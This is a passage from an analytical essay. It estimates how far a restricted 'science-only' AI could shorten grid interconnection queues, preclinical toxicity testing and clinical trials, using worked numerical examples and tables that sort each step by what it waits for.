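The same lag makes it hard to judge Order 2023, the main attempt by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to fix the queues. FERC's *Order on rehearing and clarification* (2024) describes the aims of Order 2023 as addressing backlogs, making the process more certain and preventing discrimination against new technologies. Operators outside Texas must now study projects in groups, starting with those that are ready, and they face penalties for missing deadlines. Developers must pay higher deposits and control 90 per cent of their site when they apply. S&P Global (2026) says reforms under the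 order are beginning to streamline the process, while Berkeley Lab considers it too early to know the full effect.

Projects can wait longer for interconnection studies to begin than the studies themselves take. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) covers Transition Cycle 1, a group of projects that PJM studied while changing to the new system. The system impact studies took an average of 120 days in the first phase, 183 in the second and 152 in the third, or 455 days altogether. But the projects had applied by October 2021, and the first phase did not begin until January 2024, so they had already waited at least 27 months, nearly twice as long as the studies took.

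Faster studies would have shortened some of that wait. PJM had a backlog of more than 2,700 projects, partly because it used to study them one at a time. But it was also rewriting its rules and had stopped reviewing new requests, and software could not have shortened that part of the delay.

The next group, Transition Cycle 2, had 450 projects in its first phase, compared with 306 in the previous group, but the studies took 117 days instead of 120. The second phase took 185 days instead of 183. Since nearly 50% more projects took about the same time, the length of a phase probably depends more on the official timetable than on the amount of calculation. If so, PJM would have to shorten the timetable before faster software could lead to earlier agreements.

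### The restudy loop

Many projects withdraw during the studies. In Transition Cycle 1, the number of projects fell from 306 in the first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. Those that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle. Each withdrawal can change the results for the remaining projects, and engineers then have to repeat the study.

The three projects that share a $40 million upgrade show how this happens. Suppose the line has room for 40 more megawatts and no developer can pay more than $15 million. The largest project is billed $20 million and withdraws. The other two still add 50 megawatts between them, so the line still needs the upgrade, and a restudy raises their bills from $12 million and $8 million to $24 million and $16 million. Neither can now afford to stay, even though either project alone would fit within the 40 megawatts and pay nothing for the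 upgrade. If both withdraw, none of the three projects is built.

The effects spread to later cycles, because each cycle's base case includes the projects ahead of it. MISO had five cycles open in June 2026, and late withdrawals from the 2019 to 2021 cycles had been blocking work on later ones. Two projects from the 2020 cycle were still in restudy. By mid-2024, Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, was restudying every cycle from 2018 to 2023. It also postponed the deadline for new applications.

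Some of this is strategic behaviour. Developers in most regions learn the cost of connecting only after they join the queue, so it can make sense to apply just to find out the price. After MISO introduced an automatic penalty for withdrawing once Phase 1 has started, about half of the projects in the 2023 cycle left before Phase 1 began. This suggests many developers had been using their place in the queue as a cheap way to keep their options open. In the three-project example, the last two developers also have a reason to stay in the queue and hope the other withdraws.

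A developer who leaves the queue because the bill is too high is not necessarily acting strategically. In 2025 PJM chose 51 projects for a fast track because they seemed especially likely to be finished. Projects representing about 28 per cent of the group's capacity have since withdrawn, a rate similar to that of other groups. Nine of the projects faced bills of around $90 million or more, including one of $1.3 billion. Other developers leave because they lose a site, a permit or financing. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, but these cases suggest to me that many developers enter the queue for strategic reasons, and that many withdraw because their projects are no longer financially viable.

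### Whether instant studies would break the loop

Near-instant studies would weaken the loop in two ways. Developers could look up the likely cost of connecting at many sites before applying, so they would have less need to file applications just to learn it. Some already pay for private versions of the study for this reason. Less time would also pass between the application and the agreement, so a tax credit would be less likely to expire or a buyer to drop out.

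Even with faster studies, each project's cost would still depend on its neighbours. In the example, a computer could calculate the bills for all eight combinations of the three projects at once. The last two developers would then know that each pays nothing if the other leaves, which might make both more determined to stay. Developers also need time to respond. If they get 30 days to decide after each result, five rounds take five months even if the calculations are instant. Quick answers could also attract more applications if applying stays cheap.

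A science-only AI could give developers a range of costs instead of a single figure. People would supply the share of projects that usually withdraw, and the AI would run the study thousands of times with different sets of projects remaining. Only about 20 per cent of applications to MISO have historically reached an agreement, so a base case that assumes no project withdraws is a poor forecast. People would have to update the withdrawal share as developers reacted to the reported costs. An unrestricted AI could try to predict which developers will withdraw, but developers would have good reasons to hide how much they can afford.

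Rule changes can reduce a study's dependence on what other projects decide. MISO has a temporary fast track that takes 90 days from study to agreement, according to its slides for the Midwestern Governors Association (2026). It takes a small number of projects, and its model adds only those earlier projects that have signed agreements, so MISO does not have to wait to see which projects leave the main queue. Critics object that studies for the two queues can assume the same spare capacity is available.

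SPP plans to charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt for upgrades it has planned in advance, and expects to have signed agreements 180 days after the application period ends. It has not yet announced the fee, which could be too high for many developers.

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, went further long ago. It requires only local upgrades and orders plants to cut output when lines are full. Its process typically takes 18 to 30 months for large plants, excluding construction delays, and Campbell and colleagues found no backlog of studies there in April 2026. Developers bear the cost later, when they cannot sell all their electricity. Engie's speaker put the losses at about 22 per cent of renewable output behind the export limit in West Texas.

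These systems still need power flow studies, and faster studies would help all of them. But the contrast with the main queues suggests that who pays and when they find out matter more than how fast the studies are done.

### After the agreement

Many projects with signed interconnection agreements are built late or never built. Berkeley Lab found that more than 40 per cent of projects withdraw even after signing. By March 2026 MISO had 76 gigawatts of unfinished projects with signed agreements, 42 gigawatts of them at least three years late. PJM connected about 2.1 gigawatts in 2025, while projects with signed agreements totalled about 46 gigawatts, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*.

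The operators record different reasons for these delays. MISO attributes about 40 per cent to transmission owners, 18 per cent to regulation, 11 per cent to contracts for selling the power, and 8 per cent each to supply chains and economics. PJM attributes 29 per cent of construction milestone changes to permits, which can involve disputes with local opponents, and 23 per cent to supply chains. Another 9 per cent come from testing, and the rest from other problems on the developer's or transmission owner's side. The lists are hard to compare because a delay attributed to a transmission owner may itself result from the lack of a transformer or a permit. Campbell and colleagues want standard reporting that would separate these causes.

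Faster studies could still help projects finish sooner. These studies, unlike the site study in the wind farm example, are often on the critical path because developers use the results to arrange finance, order equipment and make the final decision to invest.

Analysis might save more time by making construction unnecessary. In the example with the plant at A, the detour overloads only when the direct line fails. If engineers installed an automatic control that immediately cut the plant's output from 150 megawatts to 120 when that happened, the plant could connect without a new line. CAISO, California's grid operator, reports that such controls, called remedial action schemes, have made room for about 21,000 megawatts of connections.

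A science-only AI could search for these schemes and test how they interact, which is a growing problem in California as more are added. It could not make operators rely on them. New England's operator sharply limits their use in connecting new plants, and deciding whether to accept a more complicated grid in return for faster connections is partly a judgement about risk.

### Sorting the steps

A restudy is mixed because the calculation is technical but cannot start until developers decide whether to leave the queue. The table has no row for the backlog before a study starts, because part of it waits for calculations and part for new rules or other developers' decisions.

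| Step | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an application's electrical data | Analysis, then corrections | Equipment data | Technical |
| Check proof of land and finance | Staff review | Legal documents | Mixed |
| Build the base case | Analysis | Demand forecasts and which earlier projects will survive | Mixed |
| Run power flow, short-circuit and stability studies | Analysis | Accurate models of the equipment | Technical |
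| Choose network upgrades | Analysis, then the transmission owner | Which solutions are acceptable | Mixed |
| Divide the cost | Analysis | The agreed formula | Technical |
| Decide whether to stay in the queue | The developer | How much it will pay | Human-facing |
| Repeat the study after withdrawals | Developers, then analysis | Who has left | Mixed |
| Carry out the facilities study | Analysis and the owner's staff | Prices and design standards | Mixed |
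| Negotiate the agreement | The parties | The terms | Human-facing |
| Obtain permits | Officials and neighbours | Approval | Human-facing |
| Make transformers and breakers | The factory | The order | Physical wait |
| Build the upgrades | Construction | The order to start | Physical wait |
| Test the finished plant | The equipment | Nothing | Physical wait |

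## Predicting toxicity before the first human trial

Before a company can give a new drug to a person, it has to show that the first doses will probably be safe. Nobody can yet calculate everything a new molecule will do to a body, so companies rely mainly on experiments in cells and animals. An AI cannot make those experiments run faster, but it can help companies avoid molecules that would fail them. It can also make an experiment unnecessary where regulators accept a prediction instead.

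### What must come before the first dose

US law does not say exactly which tests a company must run, but most companies run a common set. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, describes this set in its draft guidance *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026). Before the first human trial, companies generally study the drug's overall toxicity and its effects on vital functions such as the heartbeat. As the trials go on, they may also study whether it causes cancer or harms reproduction.

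Companies also check early whether the drug damages DNA. They usually start with the Ames test, which uses bacteria with a mutation that stops them from making histidine, a nutrient they need. Technicians expose the bacteria to the drug and spread them on a plate with almost no histidine. Only bacteria that mutate back can form colonies, so an unusually large number of colonies suggests that the drug causes mutations.

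The main worry for the heart is that a drug will block the hERG channel, a pore that lets potassium out of heart cells. Blocking it slows the heart's recovery between beats and can cause a fatal rhythm. Laboratories measure the current through the channel in cells, then give the drug to animals and record their heartbeats.

Repeated-dose studies take longer. Rodents and a second species, often dogs or monkeys, receive the drug for at least as long as people will in the planned trial, with a minimum of two weeks. Pathologists then examine the animals' organs. Much of the early evidence on liver safety comes from the blood and tissue of these animals, so developers usually don't have to wait for a separate liver study.

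The table gives rough durations for a conventional small-molecule drug. They cover only the experiment itself, and preparation and reporting can add months.

| Study | Rough duration | Does it delay the first human dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Ames test | Days of growth, a few weeks in all | Yes |
| Chromosome damage in mammalian cells | A few weeks | Sometimes; companies need it before repeated human dosing |
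| Heart current in cells and heartbeat in animals | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Repeated dosing in two species, including liver checks | Two weeks or more, often four | Yes |
| Long-term repeated dosing | Six months in rodents, nine in other species | No, but it can delay long trials |
| Effects on fertility and the fetus | Weeks to months | Usually not |
| Cancer in rats | Two years | No |

The short studies in the table can run at the same time, so the repeated-dosing study usually finishes last. The long studies normally run alongside human trials and finish well before their results are needed. If a nine-month dog study starts at the same time as the first human trial, and its results aren't needed until a trial that starts three years later, an AI that made the dog study unnecessary would save no time.

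A long study that nobody has started can easily use up that slack and delay trials. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued FDA for blocking trials of one of its drugs until the company ran a nine-month dog study, according to *Making Animal Experiments the Exception*, a history by the Physicians Committee, which campaigns against animal testing.

### How a computer predicts toxicity

The oldest computational methods, called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSAR), look for links between a molecule's structure and its effects. They come in two main forms. An expert rule-based program looks for features that chemists know can lead to DNA damage, such as certain nitrogen groups attached to a carbon ring. A statistical program finds patterns in compounds that laboratories have tested, according to *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7*, a guide from the software vendor Instem.

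A simple statistical model adds up the contributions of a molecule's parts:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the molecule is toxic, each x is 1 if a fragment is present and 0 if absent, and each b is a weight learned from past results. If b₀ is −2, a molecule with none of the fragments has a 12 per cent chance of being toxic. A fragment with a weight of 3 raises the total to 1 and the chance to 73 per cent. If a bulky group next to it has a weight of −1.5, perhaps because it shields the reactive part, the chance falls to 38 per cent.

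Machine learning can use much more detailed descriptions of the molecule, along with laboratory measurements. A model might learn from thousands of compounds which ones block the hERG channel or stress liver cells, then combine those signals to predict injury in a whole organism. Tox21, a US government programme, has measured the toxic effects of thousands of chemicals in laboratory tests like these. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a plan from April 2025, cites work in which models combining such data were as reliable as animal tests, and sometimes better. Using those models still requires testing the compound in cells. Predicting from structure alone is faster but uses less information.

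Whether a molecule causes harm also depends on how much of it reaches each organ. Physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models represent the body as a set of organs connected by blood. For an organ that does not break down the drug, the basic equation is

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_in − C_out)

where V is the organ's volume, C is the concentration inside it, Q is the blood flow, and C_in and C_out are the concentrations in the blood entering and leaving. The liver needs another term for the drug that its enzymes destroy. A computer solves the equations for all the organs together.

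Over many doses, a drug's average concentration in the blood settles at the amount absorbed per day divided by the volume of blood cleared per day. Suppose a patient takes 120 milligrams a day, absorbs half of it and clears 120 litres a day. The average is 0.5 milligrams per litre. If liver cells start to die at 5 milligrams per litre, the safety margin is tenfold. In a patient with failing kidneys who clears only 30 litres a day, the average rises to 2 milligrams per litre and the margin shrinks to 2.5-fold. In its roadmap, FDA says it may use PBPK simulations when reviewing the first human dose and when deciding whether to waive animal studies that would otherwise set that dose.

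None of these methods requires a model of what people think or want, so a science-only AI could use all of them. A program trained only on bacterial tests would be allowed even under the strict reading of the restriction, but a PBPK model uses measurements of human bodies, so it would be allowed only under the biology reading.

### Where a prediction replaced a laboratory test

Regulators already accept computation instead of a laboratory test for one narrow question, whether impurities in a finished drug could cause mutations. These impurities are traces of leftover ingredients and by-products. The ICH guideline M7 lets companies assess them by computer, and its current US edition is FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023).

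The company runs one rule-based and one statistical program on the impurity's structure. *Strengthening mutagenicity and genotoxicity assessment with complementary (Q)SAR*, an article from the software maker Lhasa Limited, describes how an expert then reviews both predictions. If neither program finds a warning sign and the expert agrees, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without an Ames test. If there is a warning sign, the company can test the impurity in the laboratory or keep it below a very low limit, typically 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for life.

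Predicting the result with software saves more than the few weeks that an Ames test takes, because a laboratory first has to make or isolate enough of an impurity to test it, while the software needs only its structure. A manufacturing process can produce many possible impurities.

The guideline does not let a company skip the Ames test for the drug itself, even though the programs could make the same kind of prediction for it. This is probably because an error about the drug could do more harm, since a patient may swallow hundreds of milligrams of it every day but only traces of an impurity.

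Several other things probably helped M7 gain acceptance. Chemists understand how many reactive molecules damage DNA, so an expert can check whether a warning makes sense. The programs predict the result of one well-defined test, the Ames test, and decades of past results are available for building and checking them. When a prediction is doubtful, the company can still run the test.

The FDA gives similar reasons for accepting alternatives to animal tests for skin allergies. Scientists had worked out how a chemical causes an allergy, established methods existed for comparing predictions with human reactions, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had published validated test guidelines. Long-term toxicity is much harder to predict because a drug can injure an organ in many ways, some of which depend on other organs.

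### Accuracy on unfamiliar molecules

A model's accuracy depends heavily on which molecules its developers use to test it. Chemists often make dozens of variants of one core structure. If the developers divide compounds at random into training and test sets, close relatives of most test compounds will be in the training set, and the model can do well by recognizing the family. Developers can make the test harder by keeping whole families out of the training set, or by training the model on compounds studied before a certain date and testing it on later ones. The second method is closer to how a company would use the model.

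FDA's recent publications give no such results for computational models. In the March 2026 draft, FDA tells developers to report a method's sensitivity (the share of toxic compounds it catches) and specificity (the share of safe compounds it clears), but sets no minimum for either. FDA's progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), contains no accuracy figure for any computational toxicity model.

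The roadmap cites a validation study in which a device called a Liver-Chip identified 87 per cent of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. The chip keeps living human liver cells in channels with flowing fluid, so this result comes from an experiment rather than a computer prediction. The figure measures the chip's sensitivity and does not show how many harmless drugs it would reject.

### What 80 per cent accuracy is good for

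Suppose a model has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity on unfamiliar compounds. A company runs it on 1,000 compounds, 100 of which are toxic.

| | Toxic | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clears | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Model rejects | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 compounds the model clears, 2.7 per cent are toxic, compared with 10 per cent of the original 1,000. A chemist who picks ten compounds at random to develop would have a 76 per cent chance of all ten being safe if they came from the cleared group, up from 35 per cent if they came from the original 1,000. The model also wrongly rejects 180 safe compounds, but that matters little if there are plenty of others to choose from.

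The same result is not good enough to justify skipping a safety test. About one cleared compound in 37 is toxic, and without another test it would go straight to volunteers. If an animal study caught 18 of the 20 toxic compounds the model had cleared, only 2 would get through. To reduce the risk to one in 1,000 cleared compounds without animal studies, the model would need to catch about 99.3 per cent of toxic compounds while still clearing 80 per cent of the safe ones.

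A company cannot fix this by running the model again, because it would clear the same 740 compounds. This is a version of Kumar and Garrabrant's independent-audit problem that involves no human model. Once a company has used a program to choose a molecule, a clean result from that program adds no evidence that the molecule is safe. The problem gets worse if an AI searches millions of structures for the lowest predicted toxicity, because the molecules it selects will include some whose toxicity the model badly underestimates.

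Two different programs do better than one, which is partly why M7 requires two. If each had 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity and their errors were independent, both would clear only 4 of the 100 toxic compounds, along with 576 of the 900 safe ones. The risk in the cleared group would fall to 0.7 per cent. Real programs often learn from overlapping data and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller.

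Better selection can also save time by avoiding failures. Suppose each toxic candidate delays a project by six months, because the company discovers the toxicity only in an animal study and then has to start again with another candidate. If 10 per cent of candidates are toxic, the average delay is 0.67 months, and screening with the model cuts it to 0.17, a saving of half a month. If half are toxic, screening cuts the average delay from 6 months to 1.5. Prediction therefore saves the most time in families of drugs where toxicity is common, provided the model still works on them.

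### What FDA has changed

Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed companies to support an application to start human trials with evidence from non-animal tests. FDA calls these tests new approach methodologies, and they include cell tests, organ chips and computer models. FDA's 2025 roadmap aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body.

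The most concrete change for antibodies is in FDA's draft guidance *Monoclonal Antibodies* (December 2025), which covers antibodies with a single target, except those for cancer. Six-month studies in monkeys, dogs or other non-rodents had been routine. Under the draft, companies would generally not need studies in these animals to run longer than three months, provided they also assessed all the other evidence on risk.

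The draft therefore shortens dosing by three months, but usually doesn't bring the first human dose forward. FDA lets companies include results from Phase I or II trials in the assessment, so a company can decide about the longer study after people have already taken the drug. In rarer cases, the draft could allow an earlier first dose. For example, if an antibody does not attach to its target in any animal species, the company would not need animal toxicology studies.

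These waivers are based mainly on knowledge of biology, not on machine learning. The body breaks down antibodies much as it does other proteins, and most of the known harms of antibodies come from too much of the intended effect. A science-only AI could collect what scientists know about a target and work out where in the body an antibody might cause harm.

The March 2026 draft applies to all new approach methodologies. A developer should define the decision a method will inform, show that the method is relevant to human biology, describe how reliable it is, and show that it is good enough for that purpose. FDA will also consider results from methods without formal validation as part of the wider evidence. That lets computational predictions "start building a track record with reviewers now", as Natalie Ma of the drug-discovery company Deep Origin put it in Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates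 progress to end animal testing* (2026).

Ma also thought the draft said too little about computational models. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) wants it to focus even more on laboratory methods because other rules already cover computation. Vanda complained that the draft has no clear example of a new method fully replacing an animal test. That complaint seems unfair for skin allergies, because the draft describes such a replacement, but there is no comparable example for long-term damage to internal organs.

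Both guidances are still drafts, according to FDA's page of current policies, *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*. FDA (2026) also issued a rule on 21 September that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule does not change the standard of evidence. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead FDA to withdraw it, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026). A database of 25 past uses of the new methods accompanied the rule, but a method's inclusion does not guarantee that FDA will accept it again.

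Nobody has yet shown how much time these changes have saved. In the roadmap, FDA promised to track several measures, including the time from the application for human trials to full approval. A year later, it rated most of the roadmap's goals as achieved and a few as exceeded, but still listed a tracking system among its next steps. The report says the changes could shorten the development of antibodies, which takes up to nine years, but it gives no measured reduction.

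The report also highlights AIM-NASH, the first AI tool that the FDA has qualified for drug development. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies during trials, but it does not predict whether a new drug is toxic.

### Better predictions or readier acceptance

For some tests, the main obstacle is the lack of a proven alternative rather than regulatory acceptance. FDA says validated alternatives exist for skin allergies and mutagenic impurities, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. More permissive rules would not provide a proven way to predict these last two.

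Animal tests can also miss toxicity. In 2006, six volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412 that had caused no visible harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes their immune systems reacted violently, and several of their organs failed. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys. In response, scientists developed tests using human blood and immune cells that can detect this danger.

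A better model of monkeys would not have prevented the accident, because a model trained on animal results learns mainly to predict animal results, including those that don't hold in people. Human results would be better training data, but companies usually abandon compounds that look dangerous in animals, so nobody learns which of them people could have taken safely, and more computing power cannot supply those results.

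Even a perfect model would need evidence before a regulator could rely on it. Suppose a model correctly flags all of n toxic compounds in a fair test. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest miss rate p consistent with this record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 50 compounds, the model could still be missing about 6 per cent of toxic compounds. Showing that it misses less than 1 per cent takes about 300 compounds with no misses. If scientists know of only 50 suitable compounds, the regulator is cautious because there is too little data, and argument can't substitute for it.

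Other barriers are institutional. *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) reports on a paper by Yiting Lei and colleagues that lists incompatible data formats, too little training, and validation costs that small companies may struggle to pay. A company that wants to sell its drug in several countries also has to satisfy the strictest regulator among them, so permission from FDA alone may not let it skip a study.

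A science-only AI could help with some of this by putting old results into a common format, finding the compounds that would best show where a model fails, and designing the validation studies. Regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept when a prediction replaces a test.

Even if they accepted perfect predictions tomorrow, skipping the short studies would save only the time they add to the critical path. Suppose the studies take six months, including reporting, and making the drug for the first trial takes five months and starts at the same time. Skipping all the studies would then bring the first dose forward by one month.

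## Designing clinical trials, and what still takes time when they run

In 2025, the median time from the start of a new drug's first human trial to its approval was about ten years, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. Saving a month before the first dose hardly matters compared with ten years, so an AI would have to shorten the trials or the gaps between them to make a large difference.

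Designing a trial is mostly analysis, and an AI could do much of it in days. Running one means finding patients, treating them and waiting to see what happens. The design sets how many patients the trial needs and how long doctors must follow them, so a better design saves time mainly while the trial is running.

### Dose, endpoint and patients

Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, and Phase II trials look for the right dose and early signs of benefit before the large Phase III trials.

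A common model of how a drug's effect depends on its concentration in the blood is

E = E_max × C/(EC₅₀ + C)

where E is the effect, E_max is the largest possible effect, C is the concentration, and EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half the largest effect. If EC₅₀ is 2 milligrams per litre, a concentration of 8 gives 80 per cent of the largest effect and 18 gives 90 per cent. Going from 8 to 18 adds little benefit, and it may add a lot of side effects. A science-only AI could fit this curve to Phase II measurements and narrow the choice to one dose. With 63 patients in each group, a trial of three doses and a placebo needs 252 patients, while a trial of one dose and a placebo needs 126. People would still have to decide how much nausea a little extra benefit is worth.

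A trial's endpoint is the outcome used to judge the drug. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, predicts one of those outcomes and can often be measured years earlier. Choosing the endpoint is a mixed task, because whether a surrogate predicts the clinical outcome is a question of biology, but the regulator has to accept the surrogate.

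Designers also decide who may take part. Strict rules make the patients more alike, which reduces the number needed, but they leave fewer people to recruit. If a rule cuts the required number by 20 per cent and excludes half the candidates, enrolment takes 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times as long. An AI could check this trade-off in old patient records before the trial starts. The average number of eligibility rules per trial grew by more than 60 per cent between 2001 and 2020, according to figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development cited in the trade journal Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2025) reported that Tufts researchers had also compared Phase III plans with the preceding Phase II plans, and that in nearly all cases the later plan had more endpoints, procedures and eligibility rules. Companies evidently find it hard to leave things out, and an AI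 that recommends a simpler trial would still have to persuade them.

### The number of patients

To compare the average outcome in two equal groups, a trial needs

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

patients in each group. Here δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' outcomes vary. The two z values depend on how often the designers are willing to be wrong. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If δ is half of σ, n is 2 × 2.8²/0.5², or 63, the number in the earlier dropout example.

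Some of the variation between patients is predictable. A prognostic score is a forecast, made before treatment, of how each patient would do without the drug. In lung disease it might use age, scans and past breathing tests. The analysis then compares how far patients in each group depart from their forecasts. If the score explains a share R² of the variance σ², only (1 − R²)σ² remains, and the formula becomes

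n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 − R²)σ²/δ²

With an R² of 0.25, the number of patients in each group falls from 63 to about 47. If hospitals recruit at the same rate, enrolment that would have taken 16 months takes 12. Follow-up takes as long as before, so in a trial that follows each patient for a year, the time from the first enrolment to the last visit falls from 28 months to 24.

A science-only AI is well suited to this job because the score describes bodies, not opinions. A poor score does little harm to the trial's fairness, because patients are still assigned to the drug at random, but it can leave the trial too small. If the designers plan for an R² of 0.25 and the score achieves only 0.10 in the new patients, the chance of detecting the difference drops from 80 per cent to about 72 per cent.

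Regulators in the United States and Europe accept such adjustments when the company fixes the score and the analysis before seeing the results. Many trials already adjust for simple facts such as a patient's condition at the start, which reduces the gain from adding an AI's score. If those facts explain 20 per cent of the variance and the score raises that to 25 per cent, the trial needs only about 6 per cent fewer patients, and enrolment takes fifteen months instead of sixteen.

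### Earlier data and changes of course

Bayesian methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Suppose a company has placebo results from 200 patients in old trials and counts each as a quarter of a patient, because conditions have changed since then. The old results are then worth 50 new placebo patients. A trial that needed 63 people in each group can enrol 63 for the drug and 13 for the placebo, a total of 76 people instead of 126.

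If ordinary care has improved since the old trials, patients on placebo in those trials would have done worse than similar patients today, and a useless drug could look good by comparison. An AI can test how the result changes when the old patients are given less weight, but it cannot recover differences that nobody recorded. The company and the regulator decide how much to trust the old data.

An adaptive trial follows rules, written in advance, for changing course as results arrive. It might drop a weak dose, add patients or stop early. Each extra look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. A company that tested its results at five evenly spaced points, using the ordinary 5 per cent threshold each time, would find a benefit in a useless drug about 14 per cent of the time. Designers therefore demand much stronger evidence at the early looks. They also simulate thousands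 of trials, which a computer can do quickly, to check that the rules as a whole keep the risk of a false finding at 5 per cent.

A seamless trial runs Phase II straight into Phase III. This makes the transition quicker, but the designers must plan the possible changes, decision rules and statistics far ahead, according to *After a phase 1 trial what next*, a guide from the antibiotic development partnership GARDP. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that adaptive trials and several related new designs made up 19 per cent of trials in 2024.

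### What the fastest programmes did

Smith, Hart and colleagues, in *Accelerating Drug Development*, looked for unusually quick cases among drugs approved from 2020 to 2024. The median drug took about eight years from its first trial to its first approval anywhere. They timed individual drugs, so their median is not comparable with IQVIA's yearly figure of ten years. The fastest drug they profile, Amgen's sotorasib for lung cancers with a particular mutation, took about 2.8 years.

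Amgen expanded the first trial to a larger group once tumours began to shrink, so there was no gap between phases. The FDA accepted tumour shrinkage as the endpoint, on condition that Amgen run further trials after approval. About 36 per cent of patients responded. That is a useful result but not an extraordinary one, and I think the endpoint explains more of the speed than the drug's strength does. Tumours seldom shrink on their own, so doctors could see within months that the drug was working.

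Other companies saved time without a surrogate endpoint. Argenx needed only one main trial for efgartigimod, a treatment for a rare muscle-weakening disease, and reached ordinary approval in about 6.2 years. Eli Lilly reorganized its work and cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5. The changes included shorter waits between stages, better forecasting of trial results, and faster recruitment.

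None of these cases shows how many months a particular design choice saved, since nobody ran the same programme the slow way. Smith and colleagues also chose drugs that had succeeded. A company that starts Phase III before Phase II has finished may save a year or more, but if the drug fails, the company has wasted a large trial. Such failures don't appear in a list of approvals.

### Where the ten years go

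The median was 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, according to IQVIA's 2026 figures, which one of the company's executives reported in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The median time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025.

Part of that rise comes from the mix of trials. Cancer trials enrol slowly, and they made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The overall figure rose even though cancer trials enrolled slightly faster than before. IQVIA also found that trials had slightly fewer participants and eligibility rules that year, so smaller and simpler trials don't guarantee quicker enrolment across the industry.

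A hospital's recruitment rate is the number of suitable patients it finds each month multiplied by the share who agree to take part. A hospital that finds four a month, of whom one agrees, would need sixteen months to enrol sixteen patients. If a science-only AI searched scans and blood tests and found six suitable patients a month, enrolment would take about eleven months. An AI that understood people might raise the share who agree from a quarter to a half, which would cut enrolment to eight months. Some ways of doing this would be harmless, such as writing a clearer leaflet or scheduling fewer awkward appointments. But consent won by skilful pressure means little, and a system that is very good at getting sick people to say yes is close to what the restriction is meant to prevent.

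The gaps between trials also take up part of the ten years. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute. In the previous year's edition of its report, Roland put them at 17 months in total for 2024, down from 32 in 2022. The two editions give different figures for the same years, so the three months can't simply be added to the 17. There can also be gaps within a phase, because companies often run several trials in each. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found averages of 1.7 trials in Phase 1, 2.0 in Phase 2 and 2.8 in Phase 3 per drug and disease, though some of these would have run side by side.

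### What fills the gaps

The Tufts centre measured the gap between Phase II and Phase III for drugs approved from 2008 to 2018, excluding those with expedited reviews. Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021) reports that the average gap rose from 12 months for approvals in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months for those in 2014–2018. In 18 per cent of programmes, the phases overlapped.

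Executives gave the Tufts researchers four main reasons for the delay. Their companies spent a long time going back and forth with regulators, and one estimated that this and finishing the Phase III plan took four to five months. They brought the wrong or incomplete information to decisions. They failed to plan for later needs such as drug supplies, which can take months or years to manufacture in their final form. They also struggled to agree internally.

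A meeting with the FDA at the end of Phase II is optional but strongly recommended, according to GARDP. The company uses it to get the agency's views on the Phase III plan and on whether the safety data justify going ahead. The Global Health Network's *End of Phase 2 meeting planned or scheduled* lists what the company should prepare, including summaries of the trials so far, the next trial's design and plans for making the drug on a commercial scale. An AI could draft most of this quickly, but it could not make the regulator meet sooner or the company's managers commit several hundred million dollars.

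The AI may contribute most here by helping to choose the dose. Several executives said that Phase II data often don't settle the dose and endpoint for Phase III. Settling the dose sooner would let a waiting factory start sooner. Designing Phase II to collect the right measurements would help even more. Phase II trials already collect plenty of data, with a typical one producing 2.2 million data points by 2021, nearly six times as many as ten years before.

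| Task | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of each dose | Analysis | Patient measurements | Technical |
| Choose the dose | Analysis, then the company and regulator | Which side effects are acceptable | Mixed |
| Choose the endpoint | Analysis, then the regulator | Which outcomes matter to patients | Mixed |
| Simulate an adaptive trial's rules | Analysis | The acceptable risk of error | Technical |
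| Decide to pay for Phase III | The company's managers | The money | Human-facing |
| Make the drug for the trial | The factory | The order | Physical wait |
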